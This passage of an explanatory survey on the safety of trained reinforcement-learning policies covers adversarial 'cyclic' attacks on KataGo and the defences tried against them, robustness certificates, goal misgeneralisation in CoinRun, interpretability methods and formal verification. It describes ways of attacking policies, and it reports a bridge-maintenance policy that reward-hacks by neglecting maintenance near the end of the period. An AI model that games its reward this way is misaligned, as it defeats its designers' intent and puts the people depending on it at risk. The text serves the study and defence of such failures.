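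The researchers then repeated the attack on the protected program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games against the unprotected program at 4,096 visits. It still won 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

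The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but people can also use the weakness it exploits. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

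KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to play and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before, and KataGo's long record of excellent performance had not revealed them.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained program, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

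Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training an adversary to beat the current program and then training the program to beat that adversary. During its training phases, the program played 18% of its games against the adversary, a far larger share than KataGo's developers had been willing to use. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

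| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical attack positions, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Typical attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Typical attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, continuing the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
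| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained adversary in the table almost never beat the nine-round program at 4,096 visits, and attackers generally had to use more computation than before. But all three defended programs still lost a large share of games to opponents that play Go badly.

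The program learned to beat each version of the attack it trained on, usually more than 95% of the time. But the next version differed in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and the program had to learn each one afresh. A human who understands the trick can defend against all the variants equally easily. Adding more rounds would take a lot of computing, because there are many possible variants and finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

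Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, after concluding that convolutional networks were not the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. That possibility matters for driving because Gigaflow's policy also learned entirely by self-play.

A later experiment suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. They tested both on 24 games from the original cyclic attack. The attack's success rate was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The mixed network was also the better player in ordinary games. However, the test used an old attack aimed at a different program.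 KataGo's first repair also passed that kind of test, then failed against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports much stronger play at about the same speed. This doesn't show whether the program can now handle circular groups. They still appear among the weaknesses of Go programs in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that a human can beat the best programs by playing chaotically, as if unable to play at all, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. His remark matches what Wang and colleagues' expert did, though Ke offered no new test.

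Beating KataGo through conventional play is much harder. In July 2026 the top Korean player, Shin Jin-seo, played it three games with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points after nearly five hours of careful, conventional play, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin went on to win the series, which news outlets reported as a first for a human (for example, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*). A strong amateur who knows the trick can beat KataGo even after giving it nine stones, whereas the world's best player needs a two-stone head start to win conventionally.

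### Bystanders and interference with training

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks a policy through neutral agents, which are neither its opponents nor its partners. On a road, these would be bystanders. The paper tested published defences in simulation, including CAMP, which is designed to protect a policy against manipulated observations. CAMP had no effect, as one would expect, because a bystander who really steps into the road produces a true observation.

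*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests an attack on a policy that is still learning. In small versions of poker, an adversary learned which of the player's legal actions to remove, and in which situations, while the player continued training. In one experiment, the player's average reward was −0.06 per game before the attack. It fell to about −0.5 after five rounds of training under attack and −1.9 after 25, so further training did not help the player adapt. Part of this loss comes from having fewer actions to choose from, and the figures don't show how well the player would do if it got the removed actions back.

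The paper also tested two defences, and training with random disturbances again prepared players poorly for chosen ones. Players trained with actions removed at random lost 1.82 per game under attack, compared with 2.45 for ordinary training, but the margins of error overlap. Training against a collection of random removals did no better than ordinary training.

### Building resistance into a policy

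The defences tried on KataGo and the simulated runner were mostly forms of adversarial training, in which the policy practises against attacks. In principle it solves

maximise over π, minimise over attacks ν: expected return of π under ν

In practice, training replaces the inner minimum with the worst attack found so far, and the KataGo results show that this attack can be much weaker than the true worst case.

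Regularisation takes a different route. It changes the training objective so that nearby observations lead to similar actions:

maximise J(π) − β E[ max D(π(· | s), π(· | s + η)) ], with the maximum over all ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

D measures how much the action probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty covers every perturbation within ε that the training algorithm can find or bound, so the method doesn't require a list of known attacks.

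A robust policy must lose some ordinary performance when similar observations call for different actions. Suppose overtaking is safe only if the gap is at least 400 metres, and an attacker can shift the measured gap by up to 5 metres. A robust car has to wait until it measures 405 metres, so when nobody is attacking, it misses safe gaps between 400 and 405 metres. If β or the bound ε is too large, the policy starts to ignore differences that matter. In the extreme case, the car reacts the same way to every observation, so false measurements can't change its behaviour, but it is useless for driving.

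A certified bound goes further and proves how much harm any attack within the limit could do. Software that verifies a network over a whole region of inputs can show, for instance, that no permitted perturbation changes the action probabilities in a given state by more than κ in total. If that holds in every state the car can reach, then over T steps

P(crash under attack) ≤ P(crash without attack) + 1 − (1 − κ)ᵀ

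At each step, the attacked car and an identical unattacked car can be made to choose the same action with probability at least 1 − κ. They stay in the same state as long as they choose the same actions. The probability that their actions ever differ over T steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − κ)ᵀ, and the attack can cause an extra crash only if they do.

For κ = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the added risk could reach 63%, so the bound is almost worthless. To keep the added risk to one in a million, κ must be about one in a billion. For a deterministic policy, κ is zero in states where verification proves that the action never changes. However, the action has to change somewhere near a decision such as the 400-metre gap.

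Another kind of certificate comes from deliberately adding random noise to every observation. If each number gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the policy completes its task with probability p, then under attack it still succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. B is the total size of the attacker's changes over the whole drive, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The noise hides the attacker's changes, so larger noise gives a better guarantee. But it also hides the road, which tends to lower p.

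Huang and colleagues' attack shows how hard this is with images. Changing 28,224 numbers by 0.001 each gives a perturbation of size 0.168 for a single observation. With p = 99% and noise of σ = 0.1, attacking one observation lowers the guarantee to about 74%. Over 1,000 observations, B grows to 5.3, and keeping the guarantee near 91% would take noise with a standard deviation of 5.3. Pixels only range from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the images useless to any policy.

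The guarantee is stronger for a policy that receives a short list of distances and speeds. With 20 numbers, the same ε, the same 1,000 steps and σ = 0.1, it is about 82%. This is proven to hold against every attack within the limit, including unknown ones, but it would be far too weak for a car.

Both certificates also assume a threat model in which the attacker changes only the agent's observations, and by at most ε. They do not cover a contorted blocker, a ring of stones or a cyclist who swerves, because those change the true state, usually by much more than ε.

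### Whether the attackers are realistic

One objection to all this evidence is that real attackers seldom have the access that researchers give them. The objection is convincing for many attacks on observations. Someone able to rewrite every camera frame inside a car's computer could probably interfere with the brakes directly. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a Go attacker who can force the opponent to play a particular move has easier ways to win.

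The objection is weaker against adversarial opponents, who need no special powers once they know what to do. Finding the attack is harder. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers against the victim for 20 million steps, which nobody could do on a public road without being noticed. An attacker would need a copy of the policy and a good simulator. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one, but the evidence is mixed. Without any adjustment, their adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. However, human players who understood the attack used it to beat several programs.

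Driving also differs from Go in that few people gain anything by making a car crash into them, whereas every Go player wants to win. But Gleave and colleagues note that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity like driving. For example, a pedestrian can hold up a perfectly safe car indefinitely by standing in front of it. An attack that makes a car stop is therefore weak evidence of a fault, much weaker than one that makes it swerve into another lane.

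A common reply to the objection is that the failures attacks reveal could also happen by accident. They could, but attacks don't measure how often that would happen. The random and motionless blockers almost never beat the runner, and years of ordinary play did not reveal KataGo's weakness. These results suggest that such failures can be extremely rare until someone looks for them.

How much an attack matters depends on the claim it challenges. A single successful attack refutes the claim that a policy never fails, provided the situation it creates could occur in practice. It hardly affects an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic, as long as traffic stays ordinary, but that can change quickly once an attack is public. Soon after the cyclic attack became public, other people were using it against several Go programs. If a fleet of cars ran the same policy, every car would have the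 same weakness.

Developers can also run such searches themselves, before anyone else does, and fix the weaknesses they find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method for finding varied situations in which a policy does badly. MADRID works with any type of agent, and it needs much less computation than the attack on KataGo because it does not have to train an opponent.

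A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In three of Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the new adversary did relatively badly against the program it had trained to beat, so those three versions looked more robust than the rest. The final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of them.

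## Attempts to explain what a trained policy does

An attack can expose a policy's weakness without revealing which rule the policy follows. The rule matters because different rules can produce the same behaviour throughout training. Suppose every oncoming car in a simulator has its headlights on. A policy that responds to headlights earns the same return as one that responds to cars, and no test in that simulator can distinguish them. On a real road, the policy that responds to headlights will pull out in front of a car with its lights off. If engineers could find out which rule the network had learned, they could correct the mistake before the policy encountered an unlit car.

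### An agent that ignored the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns points, so the reward matches the designers' intention. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

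The CoinRun agent's failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, the CoinRun agent had a correct reward function and earned a low reward, but only after the coin was moved.

A score can hide this failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59% of them, but a crude program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

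The agent's behaviour fitted at least two wrong goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To find out which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so its goal was to move right. The learning algorithm had also trained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them in a test on 950 images. An engineer who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

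### How much variety training needs

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Small changes to the training levels seem to be enough, but the designers have to know which coincidence to remove.

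Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that ordinary training can miss the problem when the revealing situations are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behaviour in only a fraction α of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so

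J(best policy) − J(policy with the wrong goal) ≤ α

Training rarely finds the best policy. If it stops at any policy whose return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, that policy may have the wrong goal. For example, if one level in 1,000 is revealing, a policy can come within 0.001 of the best return and still fail in every revealing level.

The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in the experiments. A simulated mouse was trained to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. It went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, until about 10% of training levels had the cheese in other places. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold, while in a third game about 1% was enough. Oncoming cars without lights are probably rarer than any of these thresholds.

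Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return in that level. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. When 1% of levels were of this revealing kind, every regret-based method they tried solved the cheese problem, and ordinary training did not. The methods failed when revealing levels were too rare to turn up. In the game with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels.

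Another approach is to predict the learned goal from the training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes 108 agents trained to reach objects, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some switched to a second object halfway through training. The researchers then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

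These regularities may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then given it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line in colour but not in shape, 89% of the time. The results differed even though both experiments used mazes and similar networks, so a developer can hardly predict which feature a driving policy will use.

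### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One method blurs one small patch of the image at a time, reruns the network and records how much the action scores change. Another calculates how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. If the map for a driving policy highlights oncoming traffic, this suggests that the traffic affects the policy's output, but it doesn't establish that the policy checks for traffic before pulling out.

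In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents, in 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations of this kind, using versions of two Atari games in which they could edit the objects on the screen:

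- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and the map did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel.
- In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent used it as a guide to its route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways. The agent's performance dropped by different amounts, but the highlighting stayed much the same.
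- Enemies near the player in Amidar seemed to stand out on the map, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. Measurements showed almost no relationship between an enemy's distance and its highlighting, even when the researchers moved the enemies themselves.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. The Breakout result may be weak evidence against the maps, because the policy may respond to a tunnel in one place and not in another. In that case, the map is accurate and the explanation about aiming is false. The displayed score is stronger evidence against the maps, because the agent's behaviour changed and the map did not reflect it. Blurring also produces images that never occur in the game, so a network's response to them may reveal little about normal play.

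The CoinRun study had the same difficulty. Its maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but did not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. Comparing the critic's estimates with and without a coin gave a much clearer answer.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the gap longer than 400 metres?", that ends in an action. Anyone can trace how it reached a decision. Training a good tree directly is difficult, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a network first and then a tree that imitates it. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

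1. Play several games with the network and record each state along with the network's action.
2. Draw a training set from these records, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
4. Play more games with the tree, record what the network would have done in each state, add these records to the others and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. Step 4 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network does not, and these lead to states missing from the original records. In step 2, each state has the weight

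V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if the agent takes action a first. V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) is the return the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action. If that action lowers the return by 1 point on an empty road and by 1,000 points beside a lorry with a van approaching, VIPER samples the state beside the lorry 1,000 times as often as the empty road.

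The weighting makes the trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that played perfectly, while an earlier imitation method needed 7,967. Both received positions and speeds as numbers rather than the screen image.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simpler version of Pong, in which the player only has to keep a ball in play. The tree played perfectly in tests, but by the 3/n rule, even 50 perfect games would only show that the failure rate is below about 6%. They then used a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to search every starting position in a specified range. The solver found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers added a check at the top of the tree so that it chooses a safer action in that region, and they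 proved that the repaired tree never loses.

The proof applies only to the tree, not to the network it imitates. The network did not fail in the case where the tree failed, and Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it failed in others. Developers who want to rely on the proof therefore have to put the tree in control. If the network stays in control and the tree is used only to explain it, the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree.

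Large trees are also hard to understand. The 769-node tree contains 384 questions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can always look up the rules behind one of VIPER's decisions but cannot work through a deep tree unaided. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites an argument that a deep tree can be even harder to read than a compact network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that pruning can simplify a tree somewhat without reducing reward, but that too much pruning does reduce it.

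The pruning study measured readability indirectly, for example by the number of final actions in the tree, and it calls for tests with people. *ReShap* (2026) describes one in which 50 participants looked at a decision tree and a scene from the game Ms. Pac-Man and had to infer the tree's action. Such a test measures whether people can follow a tree, but not whether they would notice a dangerous rule in it, which is a harder question and more important for safety.

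A readable decision tree could have exposed the CoinRun failure, since a policy whose tree has no test involving the coin cannot be seeking it. But someone would first have had to include the coin's position in the inputs. For a policy that works from camera images, this requires a separate vision system, which introduces its own errors.

### Decoding a network's plans

Researchers can also study the network itself. When a network processes an observation, its internal units take on numerical values called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict something from these activations, such as where the agent will go next. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, although the network may not use it.

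*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent had learned to plan without being programmed to. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good, so planning ahead helps.

For each square of the grid, the network has 32 activations in each of its three layers. The probes used these activations to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They did far better than probes given only the puzzle. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave the network more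 time to compute.

To test whether the agent followed these routes, the researchers edited them. A probe gives each possible answer k a score w_k · g, where g is the list of 32 activations and w_k is a list of weights. Adding w_k to g raises the score for k. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, they marked the short route as "never" this way and the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

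| Layer edited | Agent's own route, probe weights | Agent's own route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is much better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted how an edit would change the agent's behaviour and the prediction usually came true. The random edits had widely varying effects, but the gap is large in most columns. However, the puzzles were easy, and the 200 of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of only 25 designs. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that difficult puzzles required a more precise edit, which also cancelled the scores for the other directions.

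A similar probe in a self-driving car might show that the policy is about to pull out, early enough for another system to intervene. Sokoban suits the method unusually well because each square of the puzzle has a corresponding position in the network. Bush and colleagues also had to guess in advance what the agent might represent, and they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

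### A policy for treating sepsis

In medicine, an unexplained policy could harm patients who differ from those in its training data. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used COOL-MC to study a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

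The policy was trained on a public benchmark, an MDP that other researchers built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The MDP groups patients into 716 clinical states, each described by 47 features such as age, blood pressure and recent treatment. An action combines one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

The network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that a model checker had computed from the MDP. It then trained for 25,000 episodes with a shield that replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. The trained policy had a survival probability of 87.51%, the highest possible in this MDP, where the worst possible policy achieves 63.3%.

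Gross then examined which features the policy used. Gross first removed a feature by setting all the weights from that input to zero, and recalculated the survival probability. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours caused by far the largest drop. Gross also shuffled a feature's values between patients and checked how often the policy's action changed. By this measure, the previous fluid dose was the most important feature in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to adjust the previous dose rather than respond to the patient's condition, and that it could fail where dose and condition are less closely related than in the benchmark.

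This suspicion is reasonable, and nothing in the policy's perfect score pointed to it, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Removing or shuffling a feature creates patients unlike any in the data, much as blurring creates impossible images. A feature can also rank first in most states while the other 46 together matter more. A more direct test would run the policy on patients whose last dose was a poor guide to their condition, just as Langosco and colleagues tested their agents by moving the coin.

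Gross warns that policies verified on this MDP may not transfer to real clinics. Grouping patients into 716 states loses clinical detail, and the records reflect medical practice from 2001 to 2012. The benchmark's creators also say nobody should use it to guide treatment.

### Whether a shielded policy needs an explanation

If a shield blocks unsafe actions, explaining the policy may seem unnecessary. The shield's guarantee holds whether the policy responds to cars or to headlights, as long as the shield detects the unlit car. A regulator who wants to know whether the self-driving car can cause a collision needs the proof of that guarantee, which an explanation of the policy can't replace. An explanation could even do harm by persuading people to trust a policy they don't understand. Atrey and colleagues' survey suggests that even researchers accept plausible explanations too easily.

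However, a shield enforces only what its designers wrote down. The sepsis policy trained under a shield that allowed only optimal actions, and it achieved the best possible result in the model, but the analysis of its inputs still raised a concern that the shield did not cover. If the specification for a car omits cyclists, an experiment could reveal the omission by showing that cyclists don't affect the car's steering. Explanations can also show why a safe agent is useless. For example, the CoinRun agent would still run past the coin even if a shield kept it away from every monster.

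The argument against explanation therefore holds only if the specification and the model are right, and a proof cannot establish that they are. A guarantee is more useful than an explanation for hazards that designers have already identified, but explanations are most useful for finding the hazards they missed.

Attempts to explain a policy are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Moving the coin was enough to show that the agent had learned the wrong goal, but researchers who find nothing wrong may have looked for the wrong thing. Even with a correct explanation, we don't know how often a policy will fail. If we learn that a self-driving car responds to headlights, we still don't know how many unlit cars it will meet. Even if it responds to the cars themselves, it may fail to detect some of them.

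## Exhaustive checking of trained policies

Model checking can calculate a trained policy's failure rate, which an explanation of the policy does not provide. A program takes the policy and a model of its environment and computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The calculation covers every event the model allows, including those too rare to turn up in tests.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

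An MDP leaves the choice of action in each state open. Once developers freeze a policy, the policy determines that choice, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another.

The 2022 paper by Gross and three colleagues describes how COOL-MC builds this chain. The program starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, and adds every state that could follow that action. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The program doesn't analyse the network's weights, so it can check any architecture. But the policy must choose from a finite set of actions using only the current state.

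A simplified version of the overtaking car has five states:

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| Following the lorry | Following 50%, overtaking 50% |
| Overtaking | Past the lorry 90%, following 9.8%, facing a van 0.2% |
| Facing a van | Following 75%, crashed 25% |
| Past the lorry | No further change |
| Crashed | No further change |

In the MDP, a car facing a van can brake or accelerate. This policy brakes, so the table contains only the outcomes of braking.

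Let F, O and V be the probabilities of eventually crashing from the first three states. The probability is 1 from "crashed" and 0 from "past the lorry". Each unknown is the average over the possible next states:

F = 0.5F + 0.5O

O = 0.9 × 0 + 0.098F + 0.002V

V = 0.75F + 0.25 × 1

The first equation gives F = O, since waiting delays the risk without changing it. Substituting the third into the second gives F = 0.0995F + 0.0005. Solving for F gives 0.0005/0.9005, or about 0.000555, so the car crashes on one drive in 1,801.

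A tester who simulates 300 drives has an 85% chance of seeing no crash. If none occurs, the tester can conclude only that the crash rate is probably below 1%, by the 3/n rule.

The equations also make policies easy to compare. Suppose that accelerating gets the car past the lorry 60% of the time and causes a crash 40% of the time. The crash probability then rises to 0.0008/0.902, or about one drive in 1,128, so braking is safer. A simulation would need more than 50,000 drives with each policy to separate the two rates by two standard errors.

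For large chains, a program can start with a value of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then apply the equations repeatedly. After k rounds, each value is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps, so the same method handles specifications with a time limit.

### Three bridges over twenty years

In the bridge-maintenance study, Gross used COOL-MC to check a policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. The state contains each bridge's condition on the American scale from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), the remaining budget and the date. All the bridges start at 7 or above. Each year, the policy chooses one action for each bridge: do nothing (0 units), minor maintenance (1 unit), major maintenance (2 units) or replacement (4 units). The budget is 10 units per four-year cycle, and unspent money does not carry over.

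The reward for a year without a failure is 1, minus a twelfth for each unit spent. An episode ends when any bridge fails. The policy is a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons each, trained for 10,000 episodes.

The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. Under the trained policy, the chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and COOL-MC built and checked it in 51 seconds. The probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20 years was 3.55%, and the probability that one becomes critical, with a rating of 2 or less, was 11.9%.

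Checking the full MDP showed that the lowest achievable failure probability is zero. The policy is therefore not optimal in its own model, whereas the Gross sepsis policy matched the best achievable result.

Gross then altered what the policy observed and repeated the check. When the policy always observed a date in the last four years, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The policy had learned to cut back on maintenance towards the end, which Gross classes as reward hacking. An unmaintained bridge loses at most one point a year in this model. With three years left, a bridge rated 4 therefore cannot fail before the period ends, and spending money on it only lowers the return. Neither the reward nor the 3.55% figure covers anything that happens after year 20.

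Gross also measured how strongly each of the seven inputs affected the network's output. When bridge 1 was the one in poor condition, its rating had the largest effect, but when bridge 3 was, its rating ranked only sixth. Gross concludes that the policy is biased towards bridge 1. That conclusion rests on a saliency measure, which has the weaknesses described earlier. Rounding bridge 1's rating to three levels changed the failure probability only from 3.547% to 3.542%, so fine differences in the rating hardly matter for safety, even though the network responds strongly to it.

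Gross proposes using such findings in a loop of training, verifying, explaining and refining. Developers could use fewer condition levels to shrink the model, add a penalty tied to the worst bridge, or use a network that treats the bridges interchangeably, and then check the new policy. Gross does not test these changes, so it is unknown whether they would lower the 3.55%.

With only three bridges, the model checker can compute an optimal policy, so the developers could use that instead of reinforcement learning. A learned policy becomes useful when the full MDP is too large to solve, but then the developers don't know the best achievable result.

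### Proving a property of the network itself

COOL-MC needs a finite list of states, but distances and speeds vary continuously. Neural network verification instead tries to prove that the network's output meets some condition for every input in a region.

Suppose a tiny network receives the gap g to the next oncoming car, in hundreds of metres, and computes

y = h₁ − h₂ − 1.5, with h₁ = max(0, g − 1) and h₂ = max(0, g − 2)

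The car pulls out if y is above zero. The developers want to prove that it never pulls out when the gap is 300 metres or less, that is, when g is between 0 and 3.

A quick method finds the range of each unit separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5. Because this bound is above zero, it doesn't prove the policy safe. It doesn't reveal a fault either, because h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 never occur together.

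Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. If g is at most 2, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most −0.5. If g is above 2, then h₁ − h₂ is exactly 1, so y is −0.5. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many gaps in the range.

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and many networks consist largely of them. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. Their solver, also called Reluplex, splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. They found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

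They tested it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design was a table of more than 2 GB that gave the best advice for each situation. Engineers had replaced it with 45 networks totalling less than 3 MB, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network receives another aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side.

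Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover a continuous range of inputs. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations where an intruder is directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four.

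One property that failed required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for distant, slow intruders. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. In another case, the solver found an input on which a network's output contradicted the original table, a real fault that the engineers planned to fix by retraining the network.

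Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice. None shows that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

### Present limits of size and speed

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report much faster results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, usually within seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds and splitting, as in the example above, and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows some of its results.

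| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
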